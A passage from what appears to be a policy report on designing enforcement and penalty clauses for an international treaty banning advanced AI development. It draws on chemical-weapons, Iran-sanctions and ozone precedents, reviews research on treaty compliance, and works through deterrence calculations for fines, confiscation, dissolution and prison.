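The parties did not sanction China. They discussed the findings at their meetings and asked for more monitoring, and the Chinese government inspected thousands of companies and closed illegal factories. Emissions had fallen sharply by 2019, and in 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of an insulation company to ten months in prison for using CFC-11. The Chinese government was not behind the production and was embarrassed by it, so national penalties could stop it once outsiders had exposed it. Outsiders could detect the production because CFC-11 drifts around the world and scientists in Hawaii can measure it, whereas a secret training run leaves nothing comparable in the air.

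### Syria loses its vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on its members to decide on sanctions. Article XII, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, provides for three responses. If a state fails to correct a problem by a deadline set by the OPCW's Executive Council, the conference of all members may restrict or suspend its rights. If a banned activity could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference may recommend collective measures to its members. In particularly grave cases, the conference must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

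Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the places where it had made and stored them, and to correct its original declaration. According to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria did none of this. In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the conference took away Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation.

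It was the first time the OPCW had imposed such a sanction on a member (AP, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reported that 87 countries voted in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against it, but no member has a veto at the OPCW, and the decision needed only two-thirds of the votes cast. The UN Security Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke its obligations, but Russia and China vetoed the sanctions that Western governments proposed in the Council in February 2017.

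Syria lost very little through the suspension. It remained a member with all its duties and could still attend meetings and submit documents, as Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. President Bashar al-Assad's government was fighting for survival in a civil war and had no reason to give up evidence of war crimes for a vote in The Hague. In November 2023 the conference added collective measures to restrict the transfer of chemicals to Syria, according to OPCW (2023). Assad still did not cooperate, and OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by his government.

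That ended because rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government opened sites to inspectors, but under the 2021 decision, Syria could recover its rights only once the OPCW's director-general confirmed that it had completed every required step. This was a problem because the government had inherited a secret programme whose full extent it may not have known. By the end of June 2026, Abdulghany writes, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW's staff had raised were still open.

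The members therefore relaxed the condition. In OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the conference let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that the council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal sponsored by 67 countries. In August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

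A strict reading of the 2021 decision would have kept punishing a cooperative government for what its predecessor had hidden. This is a good argument for allowing some discretion in ending a sanction, whether or not there should be discretion in imposing it.

The OPCW's members can also isolate a state without using Article XII or proving a breach. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council by a single vote in a 2023 election. In November 2026 it failed again to win a seat, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*.

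### How the Iran snapback was meant to work

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and strict inspections, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. The Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions.

They solved this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief, rather than on whether to restore the sanctions. As Sedehi (2026) explains in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another participant was significantly failing to meet its obligations. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, all the old sanctions returned. Russia could normally protect Iran by vetoing a resolution, but under this procedure it would need one to pass, and the United States,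 Britain or France could veto it.

The United States tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a participant. The attempt had no effect, which shows that even an automatic sanction depends on agreement about who may trigger it.

Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had long exceeded the limits on its nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites that June. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. It received four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief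 for six months also failed, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported. The three European governments consider that the sanctions returned on 28 September, and the European Union restored its own the next day.

### Why Russia and China refused to recognise it

Russia, China and Iran say that the snapback never happened. Their best argument, in Sedehi's account, is that the Europeans did not complete the steps the nuclear deal required. A complaint had to go through a joint commission, then the foreign ministers and, if the complaining state wished, an advisory board before it reached the Security Council. The Europeans started this process in 2020, but the commission never met to discuss it. Yet the Europeans had rejected Iran's excuse for exceeding the deal's limits partly because Iran had not completed the same steps.

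The other objections are that the Europeans ignored a last-minute agreement between Iran and the UN's nuclear inspectors, and that they had failed to deliver the economic benefits they promised Iran. The second objection relies on the argument that a state in breach can't complain about another's breach, which the International Court of Justice has generally been reluctant to accept. On the procedure, the European reading fits the resolution better, since the snapback paragraph mentions only the notice and the 30 days. But the deal is attached to the resolution, so it isn't absurd to read them together.

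If the snapback failed, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions ended for good. No court has settled the dispute. The dispute matters in practice because the restored sanctions have no working body to apply them. They depend on a committee of all fifteen Council members that works by consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from adding a company to the sanctions list or even agreeing on an agenda.

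Russia and China have used this power throughout 2026. In March they tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee, but the vote was procedural, so they could not veto it, and they lost by 11 votes to 2 (The Express Tribune, 2026). On 9 September the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor Iran's programme, referred Iran to the Council. The committee still had no chair or expert panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September, an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).

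The United States now wants to set up a panel outside the Security Council. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, claimed in October that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. A UN panel would have examined this kind of allegation. Eleven governments formed a similar group for North Korea in 2024, after Russia vetoed the UN panel there, but the group's reports don't carry the Council's authority.

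Neither side had changed its position by early December. Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) says in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate* that the sanctions bind every UN member. On 2 December Iran objected to the UN Secretary-General's new report on Resolution 2231, arguing that the resolution had expired, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

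The sanctions have not brought Iran back into compliance either. Britain says Iran has more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and that the IAEA can't verify where it is. The effect of the snapback is hard to separate from the effects of the bombing in June 2025 and the war that the United States began against Iran in February 2026. Iran had shut inspectors out of its nuclear sites before the Europeans triggered the sanctions.

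### If the United States or China broke an AI ban

Scher and colleagues propose a council with the United States and China as its founding members. Suppose the United States discovered that a Chinese government laboratory was training a model far above the agreed limit at a hidden site. If both members had to agree on the response, China would vote no. Suspending China's vote, as the OPCW did with Syria, would leave the United States to run the council alone. Neither government would sign a treaty that allowed this, since each could be the one to lose its vote.

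A snapback would avoid the deadlock. The treaty could let China buy advanced American AI chips as long as it complied, and end the sales 30 days after a complaint unless both members voted to continue them. But the United States can already stop selling chips to China under its own law, so the clause would mainly be useful if it also bound other suppliers, such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the chips. A snapback against the United States would be harder to design, because China has no advanced chips that American companies need. But China dominates the refining of rare earth metals, which electronics manufacturers depend on, so the treaty could perhaps suspend exports of those metals instead.

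Automatic sanctions are also riskier between rivals. Britain, France and Germany could start the 30-day clock against Iran if they judged it to be in breach, without anyone else confirming it. If Washington or Beijing could do the same, a misread satellite photograph of a warehouse might end the arrangement within a month. Requiring inspectors to confirm the breach would prevent that, but the accused government could then delay the sanction by keeping them out. The treaty would therefore also have to trigger sanctions when a government refuses to admit inspectors.

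The veto-free council in MIRI's web draft could rule against the United States or China, just as the OPCW's members outvoted Russia and China over Syria. Enforcing the ruling would be harder. Russia and China could not veto the Iran snapback, but they kept the sanctions committee from working. To hurt the United States, the council would need countries such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to stop supplying it with chips or chipmaking equipment. All three rely on American military support, and Taiwan's government would be very unlikely to side with Beijing in such a dispute.

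Either government could also withdraw from the treaty. If the treaty copied Kyoto's one-year notice, an American president could announce a withdrawal, wait a year and then approve any training run without breaking the ban. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal after three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

The Montreal Protocol made it worse for a state to be outside the treaty than inside it. An AI treaty could ban chip sales to every non-party, and a state that left would still be exposed to the military strikes that the If Anyone Builds It draft allows. These threats might keep Canada or Brazil in the treaty, but they are much less credible against a nuclear power that designs its own chips. For the United States or China, the main deterrent to leaving would be that the other would start building too. That could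 keep both in if each government believed that the race itself might kill everyone, but it would not restrain a president who thought his country was a year ahead and would win.

A treaty can at least stop a state from escaping sanctions for past violations by leaving. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant and sent him to The Hague. They did so only because his successor's government had fallen out with him. An AI treaty could keep states liable for past violations in the same way, but if the sanction had to wait for a more cooperative government in Washington or Beijing, the banned system might be finished long before then.

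## Whether enforcement clauses make treaties work

Fiji passed a wildlife law within months of facing a trade suspension, whereas Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and suffered no sanction. Cases like these can't show whether sanctions written into a treaty usually make states keep their promises, because anyone can pick examples that suit their argument. Lawyers and political scientists have argued over the question since the early 1990s, and a few researchers have tried to answer it with data on many treaties.

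### Unclear duties and weak governments

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, argue that states usually break treaties because the duties are unclear or too hard to carry out, and only rarely because they decide to cheat.

They start by assuming that a state that joins a treaty generally means to comply with it. They admit that nobody can prove this by counting. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and there is no sensible way to turn that into a compliance rate. They think the assumption is reasonable partly because officials have little time to weigh the pros and cons of every treaty again, so they follow the rules by default. States also spend years negotiating treaties to suit their interests, and can refuse to join. And governments treat a broken promise as worse than the same act without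 a promise. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would probably have built one too. Building it in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have damaged relations between the two countries in every area.

If states mean to comply, most breaches must have a cause other than deliberate cheating. Some come from unclear wording. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, forbade import quotas, so the Nixon administration got Japanese steel companies to limit their sales in the United States "voluntarily". Whether that broke the treaty is still arguable. Others happen because large changes take years, and a government halfway through them can appear to be cheating.

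Lack of capacity is the cause that matters most for delegated penalties. Any government can stop its own nuclear tests by deciding to, but to comply with a pollution treaty it has to control companies, which takes a statute, detailed regulations, inspectors and money. Even rich countries struggle with this. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two countries that were presumably among the most willing and able to stop such exports.

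Sanctions are expensive and hard to organise, and they don't clarify an unclear duty or pay for inspectors. Chayes and Chayes therefore prefer settling disputes over a treaty's meaning, offering states money and technical help, and making each state's conduct visible to the others. The ozone treaty's fund and the OECD's peer reviews both fit this approach.

They also think a treaty can survive a lot of cheating. American drivers often go about ten miles an hour over the limit on interstate highways, and the police mostly let them. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory, but the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States complained for years without seriously considering leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

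The argument that a treaty can tolerate some violations is least convincing for a ban on building something that could kill everyone, since a single violation might be too many. Chayes and Chayes accept that how much violation is tolerable depends on the stakes. They point out that in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan into giving up plants that could have produced material for nuclear weapons.

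Their three explanations also fail in some ordinary cases. Several countries missed their targets under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe and North America, even though nobody disputed what it meant and governments had enough time to meet their limits. Countries with more capable governments complied no better than the rest.

### Whether states only promise what is easy

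Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states mostly comply with their treaties, but deny that this makes punishment unnecessary. They compare treaties to school orchestra concerts. A school board member hears about the same small number of mistakes from orchestras in her own district, which has cut back on rehearsals, as from those in a rival district that has kept up its spending. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music.

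States choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect everyone to break. Chayes and Chayes cite research by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who searched two centuries of American foreign policy and found only forty interesting cases of a commitment becoming seriously inconvenient. They take this as a sign that deliberate breaches are rare. It could equally mean that the United States avoided commitments likely to become inconvenient.

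Downs and colleagues base their argument on what they call a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Many treaties restrain something, such as taxing imports, that each state would like to continue while the others stop. The deeper such a treaty is, the more a state gains by cheating on partners who comply. A state will cheat if it expects to gain more than it loses, so a deeper treaty needs a heavier punishment.

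In one model, two countries that each charge 100% tariffs agree to cut them. If one country cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a set number of periods. Two periods of punishment are enough to protect a 5% cut. But even abandoning the agreement forever can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because beyond that point the immediate gain from cheating outweighs the later losses. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much governments care about the future. Still, the model shows why threatening to abandon a very demanding treaty if another country cheats may not be enough to enforce it.

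A punishment has to be at least as large as the offender's gain from the offence. That gain may be far more or far less than the harm to others. Downs and colleagues consider the size of the punishment more important than whether a treaty body, one powerful country or a national court imposes it. By this reasoning, ten years in prison under Dutch law would deter a Dutch engineer as well as ten years under a treaty, as long as the Dutch government enforces its law.

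Their evidence on depth is mixed. The American-Soviet SALT II agreement of 1979 supports them, since its limits still allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%. World trade also supports them. Under GATT, the accused country could veto retaliation against itself. When governments agreed to much deeper rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), under which an injured country could retaliate unless every member, including that country, voted to stop it.

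The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons fit the theory less well, because both required deep cuts but had no sanctions clause. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so similar cuts might have happened without the treaties. That is plausible for the second treaty but much less so for the first, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union broke up. The theory could become impossible to disprove if every deep treaty without punishments is reclassified as shallow.

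Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that the water would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet nearly every owner installed them. A port inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks, which supports the case for transparency. But the port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. Inspection alone would probably have achieved little, since owners would have lost nothing by failing it.

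Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But a government can write sanctions into a treaty, which it can't do with a change in prices.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly describe different countries. For the few states that could build artificial superintelligence, a ban would be about as deep as a treaty can be. For the other 180 or so, it would be very shallow, since it would forbid something they had no prospect of doing. Bahrain's slow progress on its wildlife law is a fair example of the trouble to expect from that second group, and help with drafting would solve most of it.

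### Penalties that keep countries out

Downs and colleagues mostly consider states that have already joined a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that drafters have to deter states from staying out as well as from cheating, and that penalizing only members can make staying out more attractive.

Suppose ten countries each have to decide whether to cut a pollutant. Cutting costs a country $35 million and brings $10 million of cleaner air to each of the ten, including itself. The ten together gain $65 million from each cut, but the country making the cut loses $25 million, whatever the others do. A treaty fines members that don't cut. Joining it brings separate benefits, such as aid, worth $40 million to four of the countries and $15 million to the other six.

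| Treaty | Four countries with large benefits | Six countries with small benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $10 million | Join and pay the fine | Join and pay the fine | Ten members, no cuts |
| Fine of $30 million | Join and cut | Stay out | Four members, all cut |
| Fine of $30 million, and a trade ban that costs outsiders $20 million | Join and cut | Join and cut | Ten members, all cut |

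With the small fine, every member would rather pay $10 million than lose $25 million by cutting. The larger fine makes cutting cheaper for members, but the six countries would then gain $15 million from joining and lose $25 million from complying, so they don't join. Compliance among members rises from zero to 100% while membership falls from ten to four, so a researcher who looked only at compliance would overestimate the second treaty's success.

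A pollution treaty that only four of the ten countries join is still an improvement, because their cuts give every country $40 million of cleaner air. A ban on a dangerous technology may bring no such partial benefit, because four compliant members are hardly better than none if any of the six outsiders can build the forbidden system.

The third treaty works by making non-members worse off, as the ozone treaty's trade ban did. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus simulated a group of countries that agree on a carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. When the agreed carbon price was low, a small tariff brought nearly every region into the group. But at a high carbon price far fewer joined, even with larger tariffs, which suggests that the problem of depth also arises when countries decide whether to join.

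Threats may matter less when a holdout fears the danger itself. The campaign to eradicate smallpox could have failed if even one country had not stopped the disease within its borders. But every country wanted smallpox gone, and the last ones to stop it needed help more than threats. A ban on superintelligence would resemble the smallpox campaign only if the holdout feared the technology more than it hoped to gain from it.

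Downs and colleagues raise the possibility of admitting only states that will seldom need to break the rules, because a small, committed group can set stricter rules and enforce them. They say nobody knows how often drafters have to choose between a strict treaty and a large one. A small membership makes much more sense for free trade, where members benefit even if others stay away, than for a ban that one capable outsider can defeat.

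### Losing the benefits of membership

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, both professors at Yale, describe in *Outcasting* (2011) how a law can have force without police. They use "outcasting" to mean excluding people or states that break the rules from the benefits of cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police or army. A man whom a court declared an outlaw lost the protection of the law, and his neighbours were forbidden to help him. The medieval church similarly excluded offenders from its sacraments.

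*Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011), the two professors' summary of the argument, distinguishes outcasting from mere shaming and gives the WTO as an example. The WTO has no officers who can seize goods. If a country keeps an illegal tariff, the WTO can allow the injured country to impose the penalty itself by withdrawing trade benefits of equivalent value.

Several measures in earlier sections are forms of outcasting, including the wildlife treaty's trade suspensions and the loss of Syria's vote at the OPCW. How well they worked depended largely on what the state stood to lose. A trade suspension threatened Fiji's income from coral, whereas Syria's government had little use for its vote.

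Outcasting also requires a benefit that the members can withhold from one state without giving up the purpose of the treaty. Trade treaties offer many such benefits, but human rights treaties offer almost none, because a government can't sensibly respond to torture abroad by torturing its own prisoners. A ban on AI development has the same difficulty if its only benefit is safety, which every country enjoys whether or not it has signed. The drafters would have to add a benefit that members can withhold, such as access to chips. *Compliance and Membership Value in International Economic Law* (2018) similarly proposes that, in economic treaties, governments use access to financial markets as they already use access to markets for goods.

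A powerful member can still disable the system. For years the United States blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, so the body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can now stall the ruling by filing an appeal.

One critic wonders whether the theory of outcasting is too narrow because it treats sovereign states as the foundation of international law (*The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting*, Opinio Juris, 2011). This matters for AI because the most important offenders might be companies. But outcasting can work on companies too, as the World Bank's bans on corrupt contractors show.

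### What 224 studies found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues tried to test such claims on treaties of every kind. They spent ten years on the project, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records, as Steven Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that estimated the effects of treaties among more than two countries, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

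The studies measured outcomes ranging from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which shows how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its uncertainty. However, a high Z-statistic can come from a large sample as well as a large effect.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. GATT also had two of the largest benefits outside economics, reducing child labour and easing migration to new member countries. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall, though Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, acknowledge that some of these may lack rigorous studies.

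The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and then face few consequences for ignoring them. That could explain why the convention failed to help, but it's harder to see how it would increase child labour. The finding may instead reflect the difficulty of studying a treaty that nearly every country has joined, because there are almost no non-members to compare them with.

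The team then looked at four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under the drafters' control that seemed to improve results.

This favours Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who expected much of transparency. It is also hard to reconcile with the evidence from Vietnam that companies paid fewer bribes once the OECD's tougher reviews began. But an average over many treaties can hide a few review systems that work, and the OECD's is unusually demanding. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2016) had volunteers play a game in which they pledged and then gave money to a common fund. When the players reviewed one another, they promised more but gave little more. However, players in a laboratory don't face a critical press at home, so the game may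 understate how much reviews can affect a government.

### What counted as enforcement

Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions on countries and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement mechanisms. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*, Mathieu Poirier describes such a mechanism as a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose. The team's earlier research plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, treated enforcement more broadly, grouping legal penalties and fines with "naming and shaming" and including both measures in the treaty text and pressure that states applied themselves.

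The study compares treaties that have some kind of sanction with treaties that have none, and its examples are sanctions on states. None of these definitions distinguishes a treaty that sets "ten years in prison" from one that requires "appropriate penalties". A treaty that required every country to imprison offenders, but did nothing to countries that refused, might count as having no enforcement. A treaty that fined companies and one that took away a state's vote could both count as having enforcement. The study therefore offers some support for writing sanctions on states into an AI treaty, but no evidence on whether the treaty or national law should set the prison terms.

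It also found that treaties had their largest effects when governments signed them, and smaller effects later, when governments ratified them and they took legal force. This makes the result on enforcement harder to interpret. A treaty body normally can't punish anyone before a treaty takes legal force, so if the threat of sanctions caused the effects, they should have grown at that point. Governments may have changed their behaviour early because they expected to come under the rules. It's also possible that only governments that already meant to comply were willing to accept sanctions, in which case the clause reflected a commitment they already had.

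The study also found larger effects for treaties negotiated by fewer countries. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. He offers several possible reasons. One is that the countries may already have been like-minded, in which case the treaty would again deserve less of the credit.

### Which treaties include punishments

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, asked when states write punishments into treaties. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016) draws on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. A random sample includes the dull agreements that researchers usually ignore, so it gives a better picture of normal practice than a list of famous treaties.

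Only a minority of the agreements contain a formal punishment. States are more likely to include one when each of them would gain by cheating while the others comply, as Downs and colleagues would predict. But in *What's Left Out and Why?* (2013), Koremenos found that about half of the agreements that seemed to need a punishment clause for this reason didn't have one. She argues that states often leave punishment informal, particularly when a powerful member can impose it without written authority. States that cheat on an agreement with no punishment clause may therefore still be punished.

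Her data cover what treaties contain, not whether they work, but they show why simply comparing treaties with and without punishments can mislead. If states reserve punishments for the hardest problems, treaties with punishments will look less effective than they are, because their members were more tempted to cheat from the start. These treaties will look more effective than they are if states accept punishments only when they already plan to comply. Both probably happen, and it's hard to tell which affects Hoffman's results more.

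Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that these countries imposed fewer restrictions, and concluded that the promise constrained them. Five years later Jana von Stein replied that the Fund had encouraged countries to accept the article once they were ready to comply. After she accounted for this, most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that hadn't, and found that the promise still made a difference.

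That dispute was about a single clause, and researchers had decades of records covering well over a hundred countries. Only a few countries would be seriously tempted to cheat on a ban on AI development, so researchers may never have enough cases for a statistical test. The informal punishments that Koremenos describes would also be least useful for such a ban, because the powerful states that normally impose them would be the most likely to break it.

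## Fitting the penalty clause to AI development

A penalty deters a company if the chance of punishment, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the company's expected gain from the breach. The economist Gary Becker formalized this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Breaking a ban on AI development could bring a huge gain with a small chance of punishment, so a fine that looks heavy may be far too low to deter it.

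### When a breach pays

Suppose a hypothetical company has a turnover of $50 billion and expects a $5 billion profit from a banned training run. The table shows fines of 3% and 7% of its turnover, the EU AI Act's top rates for general-purpose models and prohibited uses respectively.

| Chance of punishment | Expected cost of a 3% fine ($1.5bn) | Expected cost of a 7% fine ($3.5bn) | Fine needed to match the gain |
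|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.15bn | $0.35bn | $50bn |
| 30% | $0.45bn | $1.05bn | $16.7bn |
| 60% | $0.9bn | $2.1bn | $8.3bn |
| 100% | $1.5bn | $3.5bn | $5bn |

Neither fine would deter this company even if punishment were certain. The 10% maximum in the British bill would be exactly $5 billion, so the company would only break even if it were sure to be caught. A daily fine can also be too small. Under an American bill on testing advanced AI, a company that deploys a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. At that rate, the fine would take almost 14 years to reach $5 billion.

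These calculations assume that the company keeps its earnings. If a court also confiscates the model and the profits, the company gains only when it escapes punishment. The cost is then the fine plus the lost $5 billion. The next table assumes, using invented figures, that the company would lose another $15 billion if the treaty cut off its AI chips for two years, and that its shareholders would lose $300 billion if a court dissolved it.

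| Punishment | Total loss | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 3% fine and confiscation | $6.5bn | More than 77% |
| 7% fine and confiscation | $8.5bn | More than 59% |
| 7% fine, confiscation and two years without chips | $23.5bn | More than 21% |
| Dissolution and confiscation | $305bn | More than 1.6% |

Dissolution seems to solve the problem only if courts would order it. Suppose inspectors detect half of all banned runs, prosecutors win half of those cases, and judges dissolve one in twenty convicted companies. A company that carries out a banned run then has a 1.25% chance of being dissolved, which is too low to solve the problem.

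A prison sentence has to deter the executives, not the company. If a chief executive expects a banned training run to add $100 million to her personal wealth and would pay $30 million to avoid each year in prison, a ten-year sentence deters her once the chance of serving it exceeds a third. This calculation is much less reliable for someone who is already a billionaire, or who believes that superintelligence will cure all disease and that whoever builds it will be too powerful to prosecute.

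Fines based on turnover, such as the EU's 7 per cent, also miss companies that don't sell anything. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product on the market, at about $32 billion. The EU's fixed alternative of €35 million would hardly trouble such investors either. A treaty could instead set the fine as a multiple of what the company spent on the banned run, which would work for both start-ups and large companies.

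### Why the chance of getting caught matters more

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its size, but real offenders don't seem to respond equally to the two. Daniel Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the chance of getting caught than that they respond to the length of the sentence.

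Florida is a good place to test whether more severe punishment deters crime, because its courts punish offenders much more heavily once they turn 18. David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending fell by only about 2% at that age. The effect of more certain punishment could be tested in London in 2005, when the police increased their presence in the centre by about a third for six weeks after the July bombings. Mirko Draca, Stephen Machin and Robert Witt found that crime there fell by more than a tenth compared with outer London.

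The severity of a penalty probably matters more to the board of an AI company than to teenagers who steal cars, because the board has lawyers and time to think. But a trial could take place years after the training run, when the executives responsible may have left with their money. A 2014 review of research on corporate crime by Sally Simpson and colleagues found little evidence that punishment alone deters companies, and more promising results when governments combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties.

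This is a reason for treaty drafters to spend less effort on exact prison terms and more on finding forbidden training runs. Trager, Harack and colleagues, for example, propose requiring data centres to account for every specialised chip they buy and to report customers who train frontier models. That requirement would make punishment more likely in every country that adopted it, regardless of how long its prison sentences were.

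### Stopping a run before it finishes

A fine still has some use after a fatal accident, but if a banned system could kill everyone, punishment afterwards would be worthless. There might also be little time to act beforehand. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP. At that speed, 1,600 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, which is less time than most prosecutors would need to review the case.

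The authorities therefore need powers to stop a run without waiting for a conviction. Under ControlAI's British bill, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice to anyone she reasonably believes is breaking the law, or is likely to, if their work could contribute to ASI. She could also issue an emergency direction to a company that had done nothing wrong, if its model was approaching a dangerous level of capability. A direction could last up to six months, and she could renew it after explaining her reasons to Parliament. Chip suppliers and cloud companies would have to report any customer they suspected of an offence, which would give her some chance of learning about a run in time to stop it.

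Scher and colleagues go further. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country could refuse. This avoids the time pressure, but it gives each government a veto over the other's ordinary research, which either could abuse to hold back a competitor.

Prosecutors also need offences that cover preparation, because the general law on attempts applies too late. In England, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school with a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached a pupil. By the same reasoning, an engineer who had rented the chips and written the training code might not yet have attempted a banned run.

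Parliament dealt with this gap for terrorism in 2006 by making preparation a separate crime with a maximum sentence of life. An AI ban could do the same, but intentions are hard to prove when the same chips can train a legal model. A better offence would punish a visible step, such as keeping a large group of chips at an undeclared site, which a prosecutor could prove just by counting the chips and checking the register. Scher and colleagues' draft would require states to put any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, in a declared facility.

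Preparing for a banned training run should carry a lighter sentence than completing one. If both carry life imprisonment, an engineer who is halfway through has no legal reason to stop. The sentence should be lighter still for anyone who halts the work and reports it.

### When the government is behind it

National penalties do little to deter a project the government owns, because the chance of punishment at home is close to zero. National AI laws often exempt such projects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems marketed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur across the countries the paper covers. Governments often don't publish their rules for military AI, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist.

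A treaty could prohibit such exemptions, but penalties in other countries would probably be more effective. Even a secret state project may need foreign chips or cloud computing, and a supplier in the Netherlands or Japan risks punishment by its own country's courts. Those penalties would have much less effect on a country that makes everything it needs.

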